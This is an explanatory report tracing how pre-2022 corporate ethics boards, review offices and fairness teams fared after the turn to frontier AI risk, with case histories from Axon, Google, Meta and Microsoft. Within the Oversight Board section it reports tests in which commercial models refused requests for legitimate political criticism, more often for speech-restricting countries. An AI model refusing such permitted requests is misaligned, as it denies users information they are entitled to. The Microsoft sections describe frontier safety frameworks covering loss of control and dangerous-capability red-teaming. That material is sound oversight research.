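# What became of pre-2022 responsible AI institutions after the turn to frontier model risk

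## Responsible AI before 2022 and the turn to frontier risk

Since about 2018, technology companies and policymakers have used the term "responsible AI" for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability in AI systems. Between roughly 2016 and 2021, companies and governments built a first generation of institutions to do that work, including ethics boards, review offices, fairness teams, and standard documents such as model cards and algorithmic impact assessments. Most of them dealt with particular applications, such as a face recognition product or a program that sorted job applicants. After 2022, developers and governments shifted their attention towards frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. They became concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning the possibility of very large harm from such a model through,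 for example, help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Some of the older institutions took on the new risks or continued as before, while others closed or merged into larger departments.

### What prompted the first institutions

The best-known early evidence of bias came from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7 percent of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 percent of the time. Two standard collections of test photographs made such a gap easy to miss, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of one and 86.2 percent of the other. On the second, a program that failed on 1 percent of lighter faces and 30 percent of darker ones would still be about 95 percent accurate overall.

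Google had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018, about 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and a dozen resigned (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published AI principles that ruled out technologies likely to cause overall harm or directly facilitate injury. The protest was probably not the only reason for the principles, since Google dates the first work on its ethical charter to 2017 (Google, 2021, *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*).

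Governments and employers, meanwhile, had begun to let software make decisions about individuals. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. Between 2013 and 2015 it wrongly accused about 40,000 people, who then lost their benefits, and its error rate reached 93 percent, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Amazon spent years on an automated recruitment tool and reportedly dropped it because it could not stop the tool from discriminating against women (Meyer, 2018, *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, citing Reuters).

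In each of these cases, an outsider could name the system, its use and the people it hurt or might hurt. The institutions that followed assumed that outsiders could do this. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) gives 2018 as the year when most technology companies became active in responsible AI.

### Five forms and their purposes

An ethics board is a standing group, with or without outside members, that advises on or decides ethical questions about a company's AI. Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, recruited outsiders with backgrounds in computer science, civil liberties and law enforcement for its board. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes their task as to guide and advise, "not to formally approve particular products". Their advice could still affect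 what Axon offered. In 2020 Axon dropped a feature that let the public send social media content to police as evidence, after the board raised ethical concerns about it, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*.

Review offices have permanent staff who check individual projects against company rules. At Microsoft, employees had to report certain "sensitive uses" of AI to the Office of Responsible AI, and Microsoft (2021) counted more than two hundred such reviews since July 2019. The review process predated the office and had earlier led the company to turn down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on its cameras. According to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, reviewers could approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it, and a council of senior executives made the final decision on new applications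 that might affect several product areas. This is release authority, the power to delay, alter or block the launch of a model or product.

A fairness team looks for bias in a company's systems and tries to reduce it. Facebook's team had a tool, Fairness Flow, that compared how well a model performed for different groups of people, since good average performance can hide poor performance for one group. Kloumann and Tannen (2021), in *Building AI That Works Better for Everyone*, acknowledged that the tool could only identify problems. Product teams were responsible for acting on the results, and they did not always have to follow the fairness team's advice. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI research division, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) that groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to seek the division's review.

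The remaining two forms are documents. A model card is a short, standardized summary of a model's intended use, performance by group and limits. It helps people who did not build the model judge whether it suits their purpose. Researchers proposed the format in 2018 and published it in 2019. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured review, usually done before an automated system is used, of whom the system may harm and what its owner will do about it. If Michigan had done one properly, officials would have had to ask in advance what would happen to a claimant whom the software wrongly accused.

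### The inventory at the end of 2021

By then such bodies were common among large firms. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) lists ethics teams or advisory boards at Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and Axon. On 31 December 2021 the main cases stood as follows (Facebook had renamed itself Meta in October):

- Axon's AI Ethics Board (2018): active. During 2021 Axon told it of a plan for a Taser-equipped drone, according to the Policing Project (2023).
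- Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (2019): already gone. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced eight outside members on 26 March and added on 4 April that Google was ending the council.
- Microsoft's Aether Committee (2017): active as an internal source of expert advice. It had helped to write the principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018.
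- Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI (2019): active, with charge of policy and of sensitive-use reviews.
- Microsoft's Ethics and Society team: active. It was a central group of ethicists who advised product teams, as Bove (2023), in *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, describes it.
- Google's Responsible Innovation team (2018): active. It put the AI principles into practice across products, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.
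- Google's Advanced Technology Review Council (in operation by 2018): active, with executives deciding the most complex cases.
- Google's Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology group: active in research and, by Google's account, "growing to 200 experts".
- Meta's Responsible Innovation team: active. It advised designers early, while privacy and safety teams reviewed products before launch, as Stewart (2021), in *Breadth & depth*, explains.
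- Meta's Responsible AI team: active, with the Fairness team inside it.
- Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team: active. Its job at Twitter was to study unintentional harms in the company's own algorithms.
- Model cards: in voluntary use, alongside company variants such as Microsoft's Transparency Notes.
- Impact assessments: compulsory inside Microsoft under its Responsible AI Standard, and a requirement that some governments had begun to place on their own agencies.

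Few of these bodies could stop a launch. Google's executive council could, and Microsoft's review process had led the company to turn down business, but most of the others relied on persuasion.

### What large language models changed

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, which also enables it to write, translate, summarise, answer questions and program. A company that wanted to sort job applications, flag fraud and moderate comments once had to build a separate model for each task, but it can now build tools for all three on one general model, often rented from another firm.

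General models upset the way the older institutions worked, because developers finish them before anyone knows most of their uses. Microsoft's reviewers had examined a use case, and the review committees in Google's cloud business had examined a product or a deal. Harm is also harder to tie to a single use. If a lender's chatbot treats some applicants worse than others, the cause may lie in the model's training, the lender's instructions or how the staff rely on it. Fairness is harder to measure too. Comparing error rates between groups is simple when a program labels a face, but much less so when it writes a paragraph that has no single correct version.

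Companies had partly anticipated this shift. In January 2021 Microsoft listed large language models beside facial recognition among "sensitive AI applications", apparently treating them as another application to review. Google's executive council went further that year. It let research on large language models continue "cautiously" but ruled that no such model should launch without a full review under the AI principles. At least one institution from the earlier period had therefore claimed authority over the release of large language models before the public had heard much about them.

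Developers also began to test what models could do, regardless of intended use. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) raises the concern that dangerous capabilities might emerge as models grow, and focuses on threats to the lives and physical integrity of large groups of people. A dangerous-capability test gives a model tasks, such as planning parts of a cyberattack, and measures how far it gets. One team may not be able to do both these tests and fairness audits well, because the tests require security specialists and biologists, while the audits require statisticians and people who know the affected groups.

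Research shows the same turn, though mostly in AI safety. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), papers on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18 percent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 60 percent in 2025. The make-up of AI ethics research hardly changed, with fairness near 40 percent of papers and privacy near 22 percent, which suggests that ethics researchers, on the whole, did not switch subjects. These figures are shares within each field, so they don't show whether ethics research kept its funding or jobs. The two fields also continued to use different vocabularies. In the papers that *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares, only the safety literature uses words for catastrophic risk, and only the ethics literature discusses participatory methods with the people affected. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that the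 language of safety on OpenAI's website increased five-fold in 2023–2024 and became associated with risk and governance.

The natural date to divide the two periods is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rival companies then hurried to put similar models into their products. But two earlier cuts cannot have been reactions to ChatGPT. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Twitter laid off its ethics team in early November, days after Elon Musk took over.

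### Four tests of survival

An institution's survival can be judged by whether it still exists, whether it has kept its staff, whether it has kept or gained authority over releases, and whether it still does its original work. An institution may meet some of these criteria but not others. Judging a change in authority also requires knowing what authority the institution had before, since a board that only ever gave advice could not have lost a veto.

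A hypothetical company has a Model Review Office. In 2021, its twelve employees check hiring and lending software for unequal error rates and can hold back a launch. In 2025, the office has the same name, staff and power, but it spends all its time testing whether the company's chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. The company has rebuilt its hiring software on top of that chatbot, and nobody checks the error rates any more. The office's original work has stopped, but an organisation chart would show no change.

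An office like this one is repurposed, meaning it still exists and has taken on catastrophic-risk work. A repurposed institution may also keep its old tasks, so whether it still does its original work is a separate question. An institution is absorbed if it no longer exists as a unit but its staff or tasks moved into another unit, and dissolved if it ended and no unit took over its tasks.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) gives another reason to keep the questions separate. The paper compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and uses "ethics suppression" to mean oversight that formally exists but has little effect on decisions. Shorter development cycles can cause this even when no one abolishes the oversight, because reviewers run out of time or can no longer escalate objections. The idea is useful, but the evidence for it comes from corporate documents, public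 statements and reports of governance disputes, which are poor sources for measuring influence inside a company.

### Limits of the record

Almost everything outsiders know about these institutions has the same weakness. Companies seldom publish staff numbers for them, and reorganisations become public mainly through leaks and companies' replies. When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team in early 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported it using leaked audio of executives. Microsoft replied that "hundreds" of employees still worked on AI ethics across the company, according to Bove. Both accounts may be true. In the same weeks, the Financial Times reported that Google had cut responsible AI jobs, and a Google spokesperson called the claims inaccurate.

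It is as hard to check whether a responsible AI team has grown as whether it has shrunk. Google announced in May 2021 that it would double its AI ethics research staff to 200, and at the end of the year it described the group as growing to that number. Alex Hanna, who left the group in February 2022, told Tech Brew that the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", and Google declined to give figures. The group was a merger of dozens of older teams, and a company can enlarge such a group by moving existing employees into it.

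Independent research began too late to show much about the starting point. Of the 161 studies of industry practice that Deng and colleagues reviewed, two date from 2019 and eleven from 2020. News outlets cover mass layoffs and angry resignations, but not a review office that handles its cases for another year. Bove's article mentions the ethics unit at Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, only to report its layoffs. A count based on press reports will therefore overstate how many institutions closed, and one based on company statements will overstate how many are working well.

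## Ethics boards with outside members: case histories

Ethics boards with outside members have left a fuller public record than most responsible AI institutions, because outsiders can resign in public and explain why. Employees on internal committees at companies such as Microsoft and IBM rarely do that. Most of what is known comes from boards at Google, Axon, DeepMind and Meta.

### Google's council of 2019

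Google created its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to hear outside views on hard questions that arose under its AI principles. 9to5Google (2019) reported that the council supplemented the company's internal reviewers, and VentureBeat saw no sign that it would have binding power. Google planned four meetings in 2019 and a published summary of the discussions.

The eight members included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a former American diplomat, the founder of a drone company and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, wrote that Google had looked for people who would criticise it forcefully but could listen and change their minds. Bryson (2019) reports in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that the members were to spend a whole day at the first meeting testing a draft policy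 on face recognition.

Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on gay and transgender people, immigration and the environment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it, and the meeting never took place. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions but named no successor, so the council counts as dissolved.

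The case mainly shows that Google had prepared badly. It can't show whether advice works, because the members never gave any. Irina Raicu, an internet ethics specialist at Santa Clara University, told MIT Technology Review that the company had never explained how it chose the members. She also doubted that four meetings a year could affect products that engineers were constantly changing.

### Axon's board and what replaced it

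Axon's board lasted four years. It began in April 2018 with eight members, according to Segarra (2018), and had eleven by June 2019. Axon chose the first members, and the board then suggested and approved new ones. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined, some partly because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

Those agreements were fairly narrow. The Axon AI Ethics Board explained that members had to keep quiet about products in development but could discuss anything Axon had made public. Engineers and product managers answered the members' detailed questions, and the chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended the two-day meetings. Axon also accepted operating principles that called for involving the board at the earliest stages of a new product. Members could receive $15,000 a year, made up of a $5,000 annual payment and $5,000 for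 each of two full meetings.

Axon's ethics board had some success. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off its products*. Members also credited themselves with the withdrawal of the social media tool in 2020 and with Axon's support for laws on licence plate readers.

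The board broke with Axon over a drone armed with a Taser. After studying the idea for more than a year, the board voted 8–4 in spring 2022 against even a small pilot, in which police would use the drone only where it might save an officer from firing a gun. On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a far larger plan to station such drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting the members.

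Accounts differ on how many board members resigned, but nine of twelve is the best-supported figure. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists nine names, and the 8–4 vote accounts for twelve members. The Markup also reported nine of twelve, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reported nine of thirteen, and a later Associated Press story implies that eight people left.

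Axon paused the drone project. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which replaced both the ethics board and a separate coalition of community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it advises on "a limited number of products per year". A year later The Markup could find no public reports from the council or copy of its operating principles. The old board's reports, which had let outsiders follow its work, had also disappeared from Axon's website.

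In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September, Axon said it was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. It has also returned to face recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could match faces against watch lists of about 7,000 people. About 50 officers took part, and staff analysed the matches later at the station.

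In 2019 the board said face recognition should stay off body cameras at least until it was much more accurate and worked equally well for people of all races. Smith says the technology has improved enough for a trial. But Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, which suggests that it has not met the board's second condition. Axon (2025) said it was proceeding with "insights from" its new council, but Friedman wanted it to publish its evaluations. More decisions of this kind are likely, since the camera Axon (2026) announced in October has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models.

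### DeepMind's two early bodies

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, news reports said that DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Neither company published the board's membership, powers or decisions, so outsiders have no good way to judge what it did.

The reviewers of DeepMind's health work were more visible. In 2016 the company asked a panel of public figures to examine its projects with British hospitals, which included an app that warned clinicians about acute kidney injury. The panel published annual reports in 2017 and 2018, but it had no power to stop a project. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google, and the panel ended because it had been built around that one unit.

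### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has much stronger protections. Meta launched it in 2019 to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms, so it was not originally an AI ethics board. It has 20 members from around the world, according to the Oversight Board (2026). When they rule that a post must stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. They can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer but may reject. A trust funds the board, and Meta cannot take back the money it has paid in.

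By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos, both board members, report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) that Meta had adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part, by the board's own count. The figure does not separate minor changes from costly ones.

Meta can still act without the board. In January 2025 it cut its fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on discussions of immigration and gender identity. The board's members complained that it had done so "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", according to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta, like Axon, had skipped consultation in its hurry, but the members stayed in their posts and continued to rule on cases.

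Their funding is also less secure than the word "irrevocable" suggests, because Meta decides whether to add to the trust. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026 Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its "supreme court"* (2026) cited a report by the newsletter Platformer that Meta had cut the board's budget and might stop paying after 2028. The next month Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced enough money for the board to continue through 2028. The board did not disclose the amount (Reuters, 2026).

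The Oversight Board has meanwhile moved into AI. In the second half of 2025 it decided its first case about an AI-manipulated celebrity endorsement, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). *What We're Working on Next* (Carozza, 2026) lists safeguards in the design of large language models and AI agents among the board's priorities for 2026. In September 2026 the board called Meta's deepfake rules inadequate and asked the company to prioritize reports of AI content, according to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026).

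Meta's Oversight Board has also begun to study other companies' products. In July 2026 it published tests of ten commercial models from six providers. The models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of those about countries with stronger protections, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026) reports that the board called this "censorship by proxy" because a government's limits on speech may affect what users in other countries can get from a chatbot.

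Other AI companies can ignore these findings. The board has sought to work with them, but Meta has not moved forward with the idea, according to Quartz (2026). In October 2026 the board addressed developers directly in *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The board can make binding decisions about individual posts at Meta, but on AI models it can only do research and try to persuade.

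### Advisory and binding powers

Critics often say that outside boards fail because they can only advise. After Google cancelled its council, Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told MIT Technology Review that ethics boards needed "real oversight authority". Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness said that members must be able to say no to projects. On this view, a company will follow its board's advice when it is easy to follow but ignore it when executives badly want to do something, and the board will have made the company look more careful than it is.

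Axon's history supports part of this criticism. The board members could not stop Smith's announcement, and six years after they persuaded the company to keep face recognition off its cameras, it was testing the technology with police. But for four years Axon had often taken their advice, and had given up a possible product because of it. The resigning members wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They left because the company had broken its commitment to consult them.

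A veto would have helped the members of Axon's ethics board only if the company also had to bring them the drone plan before announcing it. Their influence had depended on seeing products early and being free to speak about them later. A board with a vote but no right to information could easily do worse than a well-informed advisory board.

The Oversight Board's power is limited in a different way. Its rulings are binding, but they cover single pieces of content, and Meta made its largest recent policy change without the Board. An AI company with a similar arrangement could let outsiders decide whether its chatbot should have answered a particular question, and still decide by itself when to release a new model. The value of a binding power depends on which decisions it covers and whether the members can rule before the company acts.

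Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create boards with irrevocable funding, fixed terms, published reasons and a clear division between binding decisions and advice. Members could be removed only for cause. These protections would make it harder for a company to punish a board for an unwelcome ruling, but would not force the company to renew the board's funding. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, is more sceptical. He told The Markup that ethics is good, "but law needs to be a backstop".

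Four companies are too few to settle this dispute. Only Meta gave its board binding powers, but Meta's board also had far more money than Axon spent and a steady supply of cases, and any of these may explain why it has lasted. The sample also leans towards boards that ended in public quarrels. Salesforce and SAP, which sell business software, set up advisory groups with outside experts at about the same time as Axon. Those groups outlasted Google's council and attracted little attention. There is so little public record of their advice that it is hard to say whether they influenced products or just never obstructed the companies' plans.

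### Catastrophic risk

The boards that closed all did so before the release of ChatGPT, and the turn to frontier models did not cause any of the closures. DeepMind's health panel ended after a reorganisation in 2018, Google's council ended in 2019 after a dispute over its membership, and Axon's board ended in June 2022 after the company broke a promise to consult it.

None of the documented boards took on catastrophic-risk work either. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) reports that Google's council was to discuss face recognition, unfair algorithms, military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states. Axon's board members dealt with a weapon that threatened only the people near it. The Oversight Board has expanded into large language models but still focuses on freedom of expression and other human rights. The board promised when DeepMind was sold is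 the most likely exception, because the company's founders were already concerned about the long-term dangers of AI, but there is no public record of such work.

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should now create independent boards with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in mind. The Oversight Board's experience would help with tasks such as choosing members and publishing reasons. It would help less with timing, because the board usually rules on a post after people have seen it, and a ruling on a dangerous model may have to come before release. Members would also need technical evidence that few lawyers or human rights experts could gather by themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for frontier developers to have this evidence gathered by specialist organisations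 that work inside the companies and have full editorial control over what they report.

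## Company review offices and release boards: case histories

Axon's outside board lost its influence when the company stopped consulting it before announcing products. An internal review office can avoid that problem if company rules require product teams to submit their work before launch. Microsoft wrote such a rule, while Google left review optional for most teams. When frontier models arrived, Microsoft extended its existing review system, and Google gave the decision on new models to the laboratory that builds them.

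### Microsoft's review system

Microsoft's Aether Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) gave advice but did not turn it into rules. In 2019 Microsoft gave that job to its Office of Responsible AI and issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for AI products. The 2022 version requires product teams to complete an impact assessment.

A Microsoft team must also report its project if the system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists these as the three criteria for a sensitive use. A program that prioritizes patients for health care meets the first criterion. Cameras with computer vision in a public square meet the third, because they could discourage people from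 assembling there.

Reviewers still apply these criteria, now more often. The office handled just over 200 cases in its first eighteen months or so, through January 2021. It received more than 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, bringing the total since 2019 to over 1,900. More than 30 percent of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar systems, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Nearly 30 percent involved systems that Microsoft built for a particular customer, often in health care.

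A second, broader review covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same twelve months, or about ten every working day. Employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and software then assigns its requirements. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this process. Even so, reviewers can handle that many cases only if most are quick, and a careless or optimistic answer could send a risky product to a lighter review.

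In 2025 and 2026 Microsoft rewrote the Standard, with help from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. Core requirements now apply to every model, platform and application, and extra requirements apply to particular "scenarios", such as frontier models, agents and emotionally sensitive conversations. The Standard, which Microsoft began in 2019 for quite different products, now treats frontier models as a special case.

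Aether's current role is less clear. The transparency report's account of AI governance at Microsoft does not mention it. The senior body in that account is the Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Vice presidents, division leaders and "champions" in the product groups carry out the council's policies. Aether may still give advice, but it does not seem to have a formal part in release decisions.

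### From sensitive uses to dangerous capabilities

In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made voluntary safety commitments. As a result, Microsoft published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February 2025, and it revised the document in February 2026. The document is a frontier safety framework, a developer's written policy that links dangerous capability levels to required safeguards or a halt. It covers offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

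Unlike a sensitive-use review, the framework starts from what a model can do. If Microsoft trains a model advanced enough to fall under the frontier rules of the EU's AI Act, staff first run it through general benchmarks, in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, at several points between early training and deployment. A model that shows no frontier capabilities only has to pass the ordinary responsible AI review.

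If it does, testers assess the model more deeply and try to get the most out of it, for instance by giving it tools or training it further on the dangerous task. The framework would rate the model as high risk if, for example, it gave meaningful help to someone with a general science education who wanted to make a known biological weapon. Microsoft must then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, and test again until the rating falls to medium or low. If it cannot reduce the risk enough, it has promised to pause development and deployment.

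Much of this process comes from the older system. Microsoft releases models that pose low or medium risk under the same responsible AI requirements as its other models. Its AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, dates from 2018. Microsoft described its safety policies to the British government in October 2023. By then, the team's work had expanded beyond conventional security to harmful content and privacy, and the company was preparing outside tests for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. By 2026, according to the transparency report, eight firms and government institutes with weapons expertise were helping with evaluations. The red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

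Some people who work in these offices have also taken up frontier risks. Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, trained in value-sensitive design, a method of building human values into technology from the start. She now also works on frontier risks, which she says include biological weapons, cyber warfare and the manipulation of people's beliefs (University of Washington Information School, *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety*, 2026).

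Microsoft added the capability benchmarks, the four risk levels from low to critical, and strict rules for protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Theft is of little concern in a review of hiring software, but someone who stole a dangerous model's weights could run it without Microsoft's safeguards.

The 2026 revision of Microsoft's framework added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list of dangers but did not set the level of risk at which either would hold up a release. Microsoft is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. Its transparency report describes the framework as updated "to address loss of control risks" but also states that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy".

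Bias has a smaller place in the framework. Microsoft treats it as a risk that depends on where and how people use a model, and expects those who build the model into a product to test for it further. This makes sense, since bias may matter a great deal in a hiring tool and hardly at all in a program that writes code. But it also means a model can pass the frontier assessment before anyone has measured bias in the products that will use it, so the ordinary review has to catch the problem later.

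At Microsoft, the "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on a frontier model. They receive the test results and a written recommendation, which must include an argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft's framework does not name these officers. If they are the two leaders of the Responsible AI Council, one of the people approving a model is also in charge of the company's technology. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes to the framework but has no stated veto over a model. Internal auditors and the board of directors oversee the process, and no outsider has to consent to a release.

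The division that develops Microsoft's own models has also begun to write rules. Its 37-page draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, is meant to keep humans in control of superintelligence and to guide model development from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). If the code becomes important, the Office of Responsible AI will share its rule-making role with a division whose work it helps to review.

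### The joint Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI dealt with frontier models from the start. The two companies, partners since 2019, set up its processes in 2021 to review OpenAI's most advanced models before release. The best description of the board is in the document that Microsoft prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates that document to 26 October 2023.

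Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in further products. Staff from both companies documented how they had found, measured and reduced the risks, drawing on the Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of each product built on a model.

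The board is evidence that responsible AI before 2022 was not only about applications. More than a year before ChatGPT, its founders expected to need a review "focused on AI safety and alignment", and they based it partly on a rulebook written for ordinary products.

But the board could not always make its members comply. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which the reporters discuss in a Lawfare interview (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026)). According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the investigation found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without telling users, against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance.

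Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

In 2024, Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Madhyamam places the confirmation after the New Yorker article, although Microsoft may have corrected its denial well before 2026. Madhyamam does not report a response from OpenAI.

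Microsoft had already disclosed part of this in February 2023, when it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* reported tests in India and Indonesia in November 2022. Neither account establishes which model people were using, and Microsoft's reference to earlier models did not suggest that GPT-4 was involved.

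The India test showed that a review before release can come after people are already using the model, because a company may regard a limited trial as part of development. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defended public testing in February 2023, saying "you can't build the perfect product in a lab", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He had a point, since real users do things that testers never think of. That would explain why Microsoft wanted a trial but not why it skipped the board.

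In another case, Microsoft reportedly overrode OpenAI's concerns when it launched the Bing chatbot in February 2023. OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that an early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. The chatbot soon became known for such answers.

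In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo put this to an expert witness as a fact he expected to prove, and the witness did not confirm it. The outlet did not identify the review that Altman allegedly skipped.

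It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. Microsoft's 2026 framework assigns release decisions to the company's own executives and does not mention the board, and neither do the governance and release sections of its transparency report. By the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI had its own Safety Advisory Group, whose members receive a scorecard of risks and advise company leaders, according to the Sun Journal. Microsoft now also develops its own general-purpose models. Each company can therefore decide on a release without the other. The joint board has probably lost its old role, but neither company appears to have announced that it was dissolved.

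### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Google's Responsible Innovation team, known inside the company as RESIN, checked projects against the company's AI principles. It had about 30 people and carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of Bard, Google's competitor to ChatGPT. Most product teams did not have to consult RESIN, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. RESIN's founder, Jen Gennai, had to persuade them that an early review would save trouble later.

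In January 2024 Wired reported that Google was splitting the team up. Four people familiar with the changes told the magazine that Gennai had suddenly left her post, according to the extract in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. About 90 percent of the staff were moving to Google's trust and safety department and 10 percent were staying, as Chen (2024) reports in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

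RESIN is best described as mostly absorbed into Google's trust and safety department. Such departments traditionally deal with abuse of products already in public use, such as scams and violent content, so employees had reason to wonder whether checks before launch would survive the move. Some have survived. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), which opens with a foreword by the vice president for trust and safety, application launches go through "centralized expert risk reviews". Google does not say how many of RESIN's former staff conduct these reviews.

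Google also changed the standard its reviewers apply when it rewrote its AI principles in 2025 and dropped the pledge not to build weapons. A reviewer who faithfully applied the principles in both 2019 and 2026 could reach opposite conclusions about the same military project.

### How frontier review reached Google DeepMind

DeepMind already had an internal review body before the company took over Google's main work on frontier models. In September 2022, its Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations (DeepMind, 2022). Ethicists, safety researchers, engineers and policy staff took turns as members. They could suggest changes to research or call for outside advice (The Next Web, 2023). Scientists could therefore hear objections while a project was still taking shape.

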